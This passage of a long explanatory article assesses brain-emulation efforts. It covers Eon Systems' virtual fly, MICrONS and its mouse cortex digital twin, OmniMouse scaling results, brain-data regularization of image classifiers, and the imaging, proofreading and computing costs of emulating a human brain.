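In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross shared a video in which a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, walks on and eats. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company combined existing models to make the fly. The brain is a model that Philip Shiu, now the company's head of engineering, published with colleagues in 2024. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation with 87 joints based on a scan of a real fly.

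The brain model and the virtual body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. Software converts events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, into activity in the matching sensory neurons. The brain model calculates its response, and the software reads a few of its output neurons. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses next. Eon Systems acknowledges that this interval may be too long for some behaviours.

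A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, but the demonstration relies on only a handful. Two types, DNa01 and DNa02, control turning, and another sets the forward speed. Others start grooming, while MN9 triggers feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate walking flies, turn commands such as "forward" and "left" into coordinated leg movements, so none of these neurons moves a leg directly. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body.

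Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's movement from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it also shows that the demonstration leaves out one of the hard things a fly's nervous system does, which is coordinating six legs. The trained controllers supply that coordination, which the brain model could not have produced because the FlyWire map does not include the nerve cord.

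Vision contributes even less, and the virtual fly finds its food by taste. The company feeds activity from the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues into the brain model, but calls the result "somewhat 'decorative'" because it barely changes what the fly does.

### The dispute over the "upload"

Neuroscientists objected quickly. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus, who helped develop the visual model, said that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Eon Systems had not published enough detail to show that its brain model did better than a random network.

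Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues demonstrated the problem by connecting a simulated worm nervous system to a fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. Their "digital sphinx" walked, although worms have no legs and their wiring did not evolve to control any.

The comparison with the virtual fly is inexact. The Transmitter reports that Eon Systems also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas the company describes connections set by hand and walking controllers trained by imitation. Either way, the walking came from training outside the connectome. The brain model could still have contributed to the fly's decisions about when to turn, groom or eat. To find out, the company would have to run the same demonstration with shuffled wiring and see whether those decisions get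 worse.

Shiu partly agreed with the critics and told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly". His company, Eon Systems, acknowledges that the model has no hunger, hormones or learning and covers only a few senses and behaviours. The company also says the results should not yet count as proof that structure alone can recover everything a fly does.

By Zanichelli and colleagues' definitions, the walking is a simulation, because it imitates a fly's movements without the fly's internal steps. The feeding and grooming circuits come closer to an emulation, because the signals pass through the same types of neuron as in the animal. The brain model also starts from the wiring of one individual, unlike Blue Brain's rat cortex. But "upload" is the wrong word for it, because nobody has tested whether the model retains anything that fly had learned, and most of what such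 a test would need, including plasticity, is missing.

### Fly brains playing video games

Within days of the male map's release, programmers had built another round of demonstrations by connecting it to video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes two. In Alex Wormuth's version of the shooting game *Doom*, each frame stimulates the simulated fly's sensory neurons, and software converts neural activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons as a learning signal. In Jessica Paquette's version of *Super Mario 64*, Mario jumped and repeatedly bumped into walls.

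Mineault, a neuroscientist who writes about AI and the brain, concluded that most of the projects whose source code he could find did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of a simulated fly that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* said it had overtrained on a single song and could not play others, so it was making little use of what it saw. Other programmers trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome or adjusted its connections until the fly played well. Mineault wrote that in those cases "the connectome is beside the point."

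A fly has no natural response to most of what appears in a video game, so researchers have to choose which neurons represent an enemy and which fire the gun. Good play could reflect those choices, or the training, more than the fly's wiring. Feeding and escape are better tests of the model because researchers know what a real fly does when it tastes sugar or sees a fast-approaching object.

### What the wiring does without training

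Muñoz Arias ran BANC and the male map in simulated bodies in November 2026, using the neuron equations from Shiu and colleagues and no trained link between the motor neurons and the muscles. Sugar made the proboscis extend in every run. When something pushed a leg joint, the wiring activated muscles that resisted the push, and this reflex persisted in almost every test that replaced the muscles with motors or springs. In the male map, an object looming on one side triggered an escape signal on that side.

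Neither simulated fly could walk or stay upright. The leg circuits produced a rhythm only after Muñoz Arias replaced the spiking neurons with a model based on average firing rates, and the six legs never coordinated. In free flight, the fly tipped past 45 degrees within about a quarter of a second. Engineered controllers solved these problems, and signals from the connectome could then steer the fly.

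A hand-written rule steered the fly in an earlier experiment that had seemed to show much more. Minnick and colleagues ran BANC in a virtual arena, where the rule compared the smell on the fly's left and right and calculated which way to turn. The network supplied a single number that set how strongly the fly was attracted to the odour. The fly reached about 30 of 32 odour sources, but only about six after the researchers rewired the network at random while preserving each neuron's number of connections. Minnick and colleagues acknowledged that their result did not show the connectome calculating the turn.

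Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment to measure what each part contributed. The rebuilt fly reached about 23 sources, fewer than the original, but rewiring again caused a large drop. Without the hand-written rule, the intact network did no better than a random walk. When Muñoz Arias fixed the attraction number at the same value for every network, the intact, rewired and damaged networks all reached between 23 and 25 sources. The original experiment had tested whether the wiring could produce one suitable number, and provided little evidence about whether it could navigate.

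Minnick and colleagues ran more limited tests that did not depend on this rule. They stimulated 15 pathways with known roles and compared the responses with criteria they had written in advance. Seven pathways met the criteria. Those that supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input synapses generally did so, and the failures often pointed to something missing from the map.

In the escape response, for example, a large neuron called the giant fibre makes a fly jump by activating a leg motor neuron, partly through an electrical synapse, which is a direct channel between the two cells. The connectome includes only the 13 chemical synapses between them. In the model, the giant fibre could not activate the motor neuron until the researchers added a connection to stand in for the electrical synapse.

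The model's simulation of smell errs in the opposite direction. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells. In the model it activated 68%, and two different odours produced almost the same pattern, which would make them hard to tell apart. The researchers traced the problem to one class of neurons. In the animal, these neurons excite their neighbours largely through electrical synapses, but the model treated each of their chemical synapses as a full-strength connection. Bringing activity into the normal range required cutting those connections to 15% of full strength, a figure the wiring diagram does not provide.

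A connectome therefore narrows down what a brain can do but does not fully determine it. It shows which signals can reach which neurons. Combined with predicted neurotransmitters and a rough rule for estimating synapse strength, it can often be used to predict a short path from a sense organ to a muscle. It does not record the actual strength of each synapse, the brain's background activity or its chemical state, and a single map cannot show how the connections change as an animal learns.

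Researchers don't yet know whether these omissions explain the failure to walk. Muñoz Arias suggests that the cause could be the missing synapse strengths, the missing chemistry or an inaccurate model of the body. A fly's wiring might be enough to produce walking if researchers could measure the rest of the circuit and simulate the body more accurately.

Even complete success in the fly would not carry over easily to mammals. Fly brains are similar from one individual to the next, and Mineault points out that their wiring drives much of their function, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. A mammal's brain function should therefore depend more on its synapse strengths, which a connectome measures least well. Researchers on the MICrONS project tried to address this by recording the activity of a piece of mouse cortex before they mapped its wiring.

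## MICrONS: mapping mouse cortex to improve machine learning

MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) combined a wiring map and activity recordings from the same piece of mouse cortex, on a scale nobody had attempted before. IARPA, a research agency serving the US intelligence community, committed $100 million to the programme in 2016, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*. The agency planned to work out how a cubic millimetre of cortex computes and use the answer to improve machine learning.

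### What IARPA wanted

IARPA wrote that the programme aimed to "close the performance gap between human analysts and automated pattern recognition systems". People can learn a pattern from a few examples and recognise it later despite distortion and noise, and IARPA judged that machine learning could not yet do this as well. It proposed to close the gap by reverse-engineering the brain's algorithms. Neuroscientists would find out how cortex represents and transforms information and how it learns, and engineers would design software that worked in a similar way. IARPA expected the new algorithms to reach human-like performance at recognising objects, even with few training examples.

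IARPA hired three teams. One combined the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, Baylor College of Medicine and Princeton University, and the Allen Institute said its own contract was worth $18.7 million. GeekWire reported $21 million for a team led by Harvard's Wyss Institute and $12 million for one led by Carnegie Mellon University. By January 2022, IARPA's fact sheet *MICrONS* listed only Baylor, the Allen Institute and Princeton as main contractors. Those three institutions produced the cubic-millimetre map.

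### Recording a mouse, then mapping its cortex

In 1979 Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, gave almost exactly this experiment as an example of asking for the impossible. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MICrONS teams did most of it with a single mouse, whose excitatory neurons glowed when active. Over about a week, researchers at Baylor made 14 recordings while the mouse stood or walked on a treadmill and watched videos. In each session, which lasted about 84 minutes, they showed it mostly ten-second clips from films, sports footage and computer-generated scenes, with some artificial patterns. They repeated one minute of clips ten times per session to check how reliably each neuron responded. In total they recorded about 76,000 neurons across four visual areas.

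The mouse then went to the Allen Institute, where a machine cut the tissue into 27,972 slices. Staff watched the machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, because losing several slices in a row would have left a gap in every axon that crossed them. Five automated electron microscopes took about six months to image the slices and produced two petabytes of data. At Princeton, artificial neural networks traced the cells and found the synapses. The Allen Institute counts more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. These synapses are visible in the images, whereas Blue Brain's researchers had to infer theirs from the shapes of neurons.

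The data have gaps too. The recordings leave out inhibitory neurons, and people have corrected only a small part of the automated tracing. Researchers also had to match each recorded cell to its counterpart in the map, and had done this by hand for about 14,000 neurons when the main results appeared in April 2025.

### A digital twin of mouse visual cortex

The researchers could not show the mouse more videos after the Allen Institute had sliced its brain, so they built a digital twin, a model that predicts how the recorded neurons would have responded to videos the mouse never saw. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes this model, an artificial neural network with four parts. One part uses the mouse's eye position to calculate what it could see, and another tracks its running and pupil size, which reflect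 how alert it is. A large core turns the video into visual features. The last part assigns each neuron a location in the visual field and 512 weights, which set how strongly each feature affects the neuron's response.

One recording session is too short to train such a model well, so the researchers pooled more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight other mice, about 66,000 neurons in all, and trained one core on them. For each new mouse, they kept this core fixed and trained only the smaller parts around it.

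The researchers scored the model by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by the best correlation possible given the neurons' own variability, so a perfect model scores 1. Models with the shared core needed less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse to pass 0.65 on unseen natural videos, while models trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour. For the mouse in the MICrONS map, which the researchers had recorded for less time per session than the other mice, the shared core raised the range of scores from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76.

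The model also predicted responses to kinds of stimulus absent from its training, including still images, flashing dots and drifting stripes, which it could not have done by merely memorising films. With 16 minutes of natural video from a new mouse, it scored above 0.55 on the stripes, a level that single-mouse models needed over an hour to reach. For the neurons that most strongly preferred lines at a particular angle, the model's estimate of that angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measured one.

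The 512 weights contained some information about anatomy, though the model was never given the wiring map. A simple classifier using only these weights assigned neurons to one of 11 cell types with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% by chance.

A model can predict cortical activity well without working as the cortex does. In *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested the network's inner units with moving patterns, as a physiologist would test neurons, and compared the responses with recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex. The middle of the network, where activity feeds back on itself, resembled the brain most. The early layers contained clusters of units that responded strongly to everything, which have no counterpart in the retina. The last stage relied on a large number of specialised features for its accuracy, which Bertram and colleagues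 considered biologically implausible. They called the model a "partial digital twin", and in Zanichelli and colleagues' terms it is a simulation of visual cortex, not an emulation.

### OmniMouse: more data helps, larger models do not

Language models improved greatly as developers made them larger and trained them on more text. In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) tested whether models of the brain improve in the same way. Several of them had worked on MICrONS, and IARPA partly funded the research. They assembled 323 recording sessions from the visual cortex of 73 mice, covering 3.1 million neurons and more than 150 billion tokens, each a single measurement of one neuron's activity.

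During training, the researchers hid parts of the data and had the model fill them in from the rest. The same model can therefore predict neural activity from a video, forecast the next second of activity from the previous one, or estimate from neural activity how fast the mouse is running and where it is looking. The table gives the correlation between prediction and measurement on two of these tasks.

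| Sessions used in training | Model size (parameters) | Forecasting activity, with video | Decoding behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 million | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 323 | 5 million | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 323 | 20 million | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 323 | 80 million | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| 323 | 300 million | 0.34 | 0.76 |

Beyond 80 million parameters, a larger model predicted neural activity hardly any better. More sessions kept helping at every model size tested. Decoding behaviour gained more from larger models, and Willeke and colleagues think the largest might have improved further with longer training. (These scores make no allowance for the neurons' variability, so they look much lower than the digital twin's and cannot be compared with them.)

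Using a larger model and more computing power, the usual way to improve AI, therefore helps little here without more recordings. Recordings are harder to get than the internet text available to developers of language models, because every token in OmniMouse came from an animal under a microscope. The recordings may also need to be more varied, since the mice watched a limited range of videos with their heads held still and had no task to perform.

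Performance also improves slowly with more data. Forty times as many sessions raised the small model's forecasting score from 0.25 to 0.32. Willeke and colleagues found only gradual improvement, though they suggest that much richer data might produce sudden new abilities, as they say happened with language models.

### Neurons with similar preferences connect

The wiring map alone could not show whether neurons with similar preferences tend to connect, so researchers also used the digital twin. Earlier experiments had suggested that they do, in line with the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that neurons which fire together wire together, but those studies mostly covered small volumes within one layer of cortex. The pattern might also have a simpler explanation, that similar neurons lie close together and synapses form wherever axons and dendrites happen to meet.

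Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*. They identified 4,811 recorded neurons that received synapses from 148 neurons whose axons people had proofread. For comparison, they used neurons whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of the same axons without forming a synapse, and others in the same region that never came so close. They ran 250 new video clips through the digital twin and measured how similarly each pair of neurons responded.

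Connected pairs were the most similar, followed by pairs that came close without connecting, and then all other pairs. Axons therefore tend to grow near similar cells, and they also connect more often to the similar cells among those within reach. The pattern held within and between visual areas, including for connections from later areas to earlier ones. A shared preference for what appears in the image predicted which nearby cells an axon connected to, but a shared preference for where it appears did not.

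The rule is a tendency and leaves most of the wiring unexplained. For example, similar pairs also had larger synapses, but the correlation was 0.032, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in size. The analysis also used only one mouse. Even so, the result shows a weakness in Blue Brain's method, which had no information about what each neuron responds to.

Ding and colleagues then looked for the rule in an artificial network of 1,000 units trained to classify images. Before training, the network showed much less of the pattern. After training, units with similar responses were more likely to be strongly connected, as in the mouse, and removing those connections hurt performance more than removing random ones of the same strength. This suggests that the rule is useful for vision. But an ordinary network learns the rule through standard training, so engineers would probably gain little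 by building it in.

### What machine learning gained

IARPA says that in mid-2019 the programme showed for the first time that an algorithm informed by neuroscience could beat the best existing ones, and that the final algorithms coped better with noise. It does not name the algorithms. The closest match in the published research is a paper from the Baylor team later that year, *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019). It addresses a known weakness of image classifiers, which can fail when images contain added noise that barely troubles a human viewer.

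They showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs while recording about 8,000 neurons at a time. For each pair of photographs, they calculated how similar the mouse's responses were. They then trained a classifier in the normal way, but with a second error added for each pair:

L = L_task + α · (arctanh S_network − arctanh S_mouse)²

L_task is the ordinary classification error. S_mouse is the similarity of the mouse's responses to the two pictures, on a scale from −1 to 1, and S_network is the same quantity for the classifier's internal features. The arctanh function stretches the ends of the scale, and α sets the weight given to the mouse data. The classifier therefore learned its task while organising images roughly as a mouse's cortex does.

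At the highest noise level, the network trained with mouse data got about 50% of images right, compared with about 20% for the same network without it. Scrambled mouse data and the raw recordings both helped less. The raw recordings were so noisy that Li and colleagues had to clean them using a neural network trained to predict the responses. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) reports a similar gain in robustness using recordings from monkeys.

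Later work suggests that the mouse data were unnecessary. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, proposed that the brain data help partly by making the network rely more on coarse patterns in an image and less on fine detail. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, found a correlation of 0.83 between the mouse-based similarities and similarities computed directly from the images' pixels. They kept the formula but replaced S_mouse with a crude rule. In their main setting, pairs with a pixel similarity above 0.8 counted as alike, pairs below −0.8 as opposites, and the rest as unrelated.

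Networks trained on this rule resisted noise about as well as those trained on mouse data. Both versions failed against the same type of deliberate attack, and the pixel version did worse than networks trained directly on altered images. The mouse recordings led researchers to a useful technique that can now be used without the recordings.

This falls well short of IARPA's goals. The method uses recordings but no wiring data, so the expensive map contributed nothing to it. It makes software more resistant to noise, which was one of IARPA's goals, but does not enable it to learn from a few examples as humans can. None of the ten main papers listed on MICrONS Explorer, the project's data site, presents a new learning rule for AI; they cover cell types, wiring, predicted responses and software for handling the map.

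People close to the programme judge it more kindly. John Ngai, who directs the US government's NIH BRAIN Initiative, asked in the initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* whether AI can improve by learning how the brain learns, and wrote that the answer was now "closer to 'yes.'" But he expected AI to benefit in the future and did not point to an existing system. David Markowitz, who had managed the programme at IARPA, told the Allen Institute that the results were "a watershed moment for neuroscience". That is a fair description, but the original plan was for a different achievement.

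Most of the influence ran from AI to neuroscience. Neural networks traced the neurons, found the synapses, cleaned the recordings and predicted the responses. Wang and colleagues took the idea of a large reusable model from recent advances in AI, and OmniMouse is built from transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The programme shows that AI can do a lot for brain research, but it provides little evidence that this kind of research will speed up AI.

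### The microprocessor test

IARPA's plan assumed that enough data about a circuit would reveal its algorithm. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this assumption on the MOS 6502, a chip used in early Apple and Commodore computers, whose workings engineers already know. They used a simulation that tracks all 3,510 of its transistors, and treated starting up each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as a behaviour of the chip. They could record everything in the chip and damage any part of it, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

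They then applied standard methods from neuroscience. An analysis of the chip's connectome sorted the transistors into several types, although physically there is only one. Removing transistors one at a time showed that 1,560 were necessary for all three games and 1,565 for none. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. These transistors carry out basic operations, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game, but a careless researcher might mistake one for a "Donkey Kong transistor".

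Other methods misled in similar ways. Some transistors switched on more often when the last pixel drawn had a certain brightness, much as neurons respond more to certain stimuli, but they had no direct role in setting the brightness. Average activity in parts of the chip showed rhythms like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of which parts influence which found some real links and missed others. The most successful method reduced all the activity to six underlying signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. None of these methods came close to showing what an engineering student knows, which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result.

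Jonas and Kording concluded that current methods might fail to explain the brain "regardless of the amount of data". Jonas told Science News (*What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*) that when he presented the work at a workshop, some listeners wished they had done it themselves, while others said he was taking the analogy too far and attacking a straw man.

The critics have a point, because a chip has a central clock and a design that people drew up in advance, and a brain has neither. Neuroscientists also try to design tasks that isolate one mental operation, but starting a video game uses most of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording conceded that simpler tasks would have made the damage experiments more informative, though they doubted that anyone can isolate a single operation in a brain either.

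Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, accepted the need for such tests but proposed artificial neural networks as a better subject than a chip. They are more like brains, and researchers can record and alter every unit. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network solves its task, so a method cannot appear to succeed just because the researcher already knows the answer. The researcher has to predict the result of a new experiment on the network and then run it. Some familiar assumptions had already failed this kind of test. For example, neuroscientists would have singled out units that responded mainly to one type of image as important, but these units often mattered little to the network's performance.

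Another reply concerned what counts as success. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) argues that neuroscience needs a formal definition of reverse engineering, and treats it as "faithful summarization", which means producing an account that is true to the computation and much shorter than a full description of the circuit. By that standard, a digital twin falls short however well it predicts, because it replaces one complicated network with another. The rule that similar neurons connect is short enough, but it describes a wiring pattern without explaining how the mouse recognises anything.

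The microprocessor test is much less discouraging for copying a brain than for IARPA's plan to borrow the brain's algorithms, which depended on understanding the brain. Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip perfectly because they had its complete wiring and knew exactly how a transistor behaves. Their neuroscience methods contributed nothing to that simulation. Someone with equally good data on a brain might be able to copy it without understanding it.

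### Towards a whole mouse brain

The next American effort, BRAIN CONNECTS, grew partly out of MICrONS, but its main goal is the map itself. It aims to produce a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, and one of the human brain at lower resolution. The BRAIN Initiative, which began under President Obama and later helped to fund MICrONS, runs the programme and also pays for further proofreading of the original cubic millimetre.

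A mouse brain is about 500 times the size of the MICrONS sample. At that project's pace, its five microscopes would need roughly 250 years to image a whole brain, and the images would fill about a thousand petabytes. Ngai wrote in 2025 that the work was under way and would take many years. More microscopes can shorten the imaging, but proofreading appears harder to speed up, given that the wiring rule was based on only 148 corrected axons.

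Many of the axons entering the cubic millimetre come from cells nobody can identify, a serious defect it shares with Blue Brain's smaller block. A map of the whole brain would show where those axons start, but researchers still cannot record all of those neurons in the same animal before mapping it.

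## What emulating a whole human brain would take

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, and nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain in full. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, published a roadmap for copying a human brain. They proposed scanning a preserved brain in fine detail, using software to turn the images into a model of its neurons, and running the model with a real or simulated body. They did not expect the copy to match the original spike for spike, because tiny errors grow over time, so they suggested tolerating errors smaller than the brain's own variation from one trial to the next.

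The roadmap left open how much biological detail a copy needs, so its estimates of computing power ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. El Capitan, one of the fastest supercomputers, performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸. That is more than a thousand times the lowest estimate, but meeting the highest would take nearly 600 billion such machines. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues found that the necessary level of detail was still unsettled, so they estimated what two particular levels would require.

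### Imaging 1.2 litres of tissue

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide. To follow them, researchers want each voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) to measure about 10 nanometres a side. A cubic millimetre then contains 10¹⁵ voxels, and a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and, allowing for downtime, record up to 200 million voxels a second. One of them would therefore need

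5 × 10¹⁷ voxels ÷ (2 × 10⁸ voxels per second) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 80 years

to image a mouse brain, or 20 of them would need four years. A human brain would take 2,400 times as long, about 190,000 microscope-years. Finishing in a decade would require 19,000 microscopes. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, they would cost between $10 billion and $190 billion, and maintenance costs about as much again over three to five years.

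The 80-year figure is optimistic because it assumes that every microscope keeps up its best sustained speed. Zanichelli and colleagues also extrapolate from a current project that aims to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain. At that project's pace, imaging a whole mouse brain would take 40 to 50 microscopes five years, or 200 to 250 microscope-years, and imaging a human brain would take around half a million microscope-years.

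Expansion microscopy uses an ordinary light microscope instead of an electron microscope. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly, which makes tiny details large enough to see. In 2025 researchers used a method called LICONN to expand pieces of mouse brain about 16-fold in each direction, and traced the neurons in them about as accurately as with electron microscopy. Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours, a rate of about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, which is slower than electron microscopy.

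The microscope was a standard model, though, and faster ones exist. One of these, ExA-SPIM, records 56 times as many voxels per second and costs $175,000 to $250,000, but its images are too coarse for tracing every neuron. If engineers could give it LICONN's resolution without losing speed, the time needed to image a human brain would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years.

| Method | Microscope-years for a human brain | Status |
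|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 91 beams | 190,000 at best sustained speed | In use on small samples |
| Expansion microscopy (LICONN) | 900,000 | Shown on a thousandth of a cubic millimetre |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | 16,000 | Nobody has built it |

The last option would need $3 billion to $4 billion worth of microscopes to finish in a year. It would also need a very large laboratory, because a brain enlarged 16-fold in each direction fills about 5,000 litres. Nobody has tried expansion on anything near that scale, and tissue distortion and differences between batches are unsolved problems.

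Expansion also makes it easier to study a synapse's chemistry, which may matter more than its price advantage. Electron microscopes produce grey images that show little of this chemistry. In expanded tissue, technicians can attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins to distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and can also find the electrical connections that fly maps miss. Labelling many proteins takes repeated rounds of staining and imaging, though software can learn to predict some of them from the structure alone.

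Storage is a smaller obstacle. At two bytes per voxel, images of a human brain would fill about 2.4 zettabytes, or 15% of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. But researchers have compressed electron microscope images 128-fold without harming the later tracing. The same compression would reduce the total to about 19 exabytes, and the largest data centres already hold several exabytes.

### Tracing 86 billion neurons

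The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also harder to trace because they are larger and have more branches. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. Schons calculates that mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require cutting the total cost to about one cent per neuron.

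The largest sample of human brain imaged in this detail is about a cubic millimetre of cortex removed during epilepsy surgery. Software found about 16,000 neurons in it. When the researchers published the map in 2024, people had proofread 104 of these neurons, spending more than 3.5 hours on each. At that rate, proofreading a whole brain would take 300 billion hours.

Google's PATHFINDER software, released in 2025, was trained on thousands of verified neurons to recognise realistic branch shapes, and it rejects joins between fragments that would produce implausible ones. On high-quality images, it increased proofreading speed 84-fold, to about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that speed, proofreading a mouse brain would still take over seven million hours, and a human brain would take 18 billion, equivalent to nine million people working full time for a year. Better AI could reduce these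 times much further without any change to the microscopes, because tracing is done on computers.

Another approach is to label neurons so they are easier to trace. The non-profit E11 Bio uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 marker proteins to a mouse's brain. Each neuron makes its own combination, which works as a barcode, so software can recognise two pieces of the same cell even when the tissue between them is damaged. In a test on mouse hippocampus, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. But neurons must be alive to make the proteins, so a person would need the gene treatment before death, and no existing virus reaches nearly all the neurons in a brain.

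### Estimating synapse strength from images

A modeller also has to know how strongly each synapse acts, and recordings will not provide this for a human brain. During brain surgery, the newest probes can record up to about 100 neurons at once for 10 to 20 minutes. Optical methods can record more neurons in animals, but they require genetic changes to the neurons, and light does not reach the deeper parts of a large brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible.

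The strengths would therefore have to come from the images, and there is encouraging evidence that they could. In 2021 Holler and colleagues measured connections between neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope. Larger synapses were reliably stronger. With a similar rule for human tissue and labels for the proteins at each synapse, researchers might be able to estimate reasonable strengths for the whole map.

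Researchers would still struggle to check the emulation, because they cannot silence cell types in a person as they can in a fly. They could compare its behaviour with the original person's, but a simulation that works differently inside might also pass that test.

### How many chips the calculation needs

The simpler of Zanichelli and colleagues' two scenarios uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments with ion channels, and lets synapses briefly strengthen or weaken after use. The program advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so it updates everything 10,000 times per simulated second.

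Synapses account for nearly all the work. Nobody knows exactly how many a human brain has, and estimates run from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. With 170 trillion, and eight arithmetic operations for each update, the detailed scenario requires

1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 10⁴ updates per second × 8 operations ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

The neurons add only about 2% to this. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of their report, give a rounded figure of 10¹⁹. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 67 × 10¹² ordinary operations a second, so real-time speed would take

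1.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (67 × 10¹²) ≈ 200,000 chips

The report describes such a model as within the capabilities of Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips built by the AI company xAI. That comparison uses the chip's speed at multiplying dense grids of numbers, the main operation in AI models, which is much higher than its speed at ordinary arithmetic. A brain's connections are sparse and irregular, so a simulation could make little use of that higher speed. For ordinary arithmetic, 100,000 H100s supply about half the computing power the model needs.

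### Why memory becomes the limit

Moving the data is harder than doing the arithmetic. Before a chip can update a synapse, it must fetch the synapse's current state from memory. If each state takes 16 bytes, the states of 170 trillion synapses fill 2.7 petabytes, and reading them all 10,000 times a second means moving 27 exabytes every second. An H100 can move about 3 terabytes a second, so the job would take nine million of them. Hardware trends are making the problem worse. Over the past two decades, the arithmetic speed of chips has tripled every two years, while their memory speed has grown only 1.6-fold every two years.

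Most of these updates are unnecessary. Many neurons in the human cortex fire only a few times a second or less, so a synapse usually has nothing new to process. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how much the synapse's state has faded since the last spike. If each synapse receives one spike a second on average, and each spike takes 100 operations to process, the synapses need only 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The neurons still need regular updates, which take 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. About 5,000 H100s could do all the arithmetic.

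An idle synapse still takes up space, however. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so simply holding the model requires

2.7 × 10¹⁵ bytes ÷ (80 × 10⁹ bytes) ≈ 34,000 chips

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the memory would take 1 to 3 petabytes, or about 12,500 to 37,500 chips. Schons estimates 20,000 chips. A total of 10,000 to 40,000 is therefore reasonable for the detailed scenario, but it depends on several favourable assumptions.

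Neither of the report's scenarios includes long-term learning, and storing the extra information each synapse needs for it could double the memory required. Getting back down to 10,000 H100s would then mean storing numbers less precisely and deleting most of the weaker synapses, and nobody has shown that a brain model would still work after these changes. A safer way to reduce the number of chips is to use newer ones with more memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, so about 9,400 of them could hold the original 2.7 petabytes.

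The chips must also exchange spikes fast enough to keep up with real time. Event-driven programs lose some of their advantage when many neurons fire at once, and few programs that run brain models on AI chips can work in an event-driven way yet.

All these figures would rise if a copy needed more than five compartments per neuron, or if it had to include glia and neuromodulators. Very detailed neuron models use hundreds of compartments. Simulating every atom is out of reach even for a single neuron, because such simulations typically cover only billionths of a second.

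### The rules of plasticity

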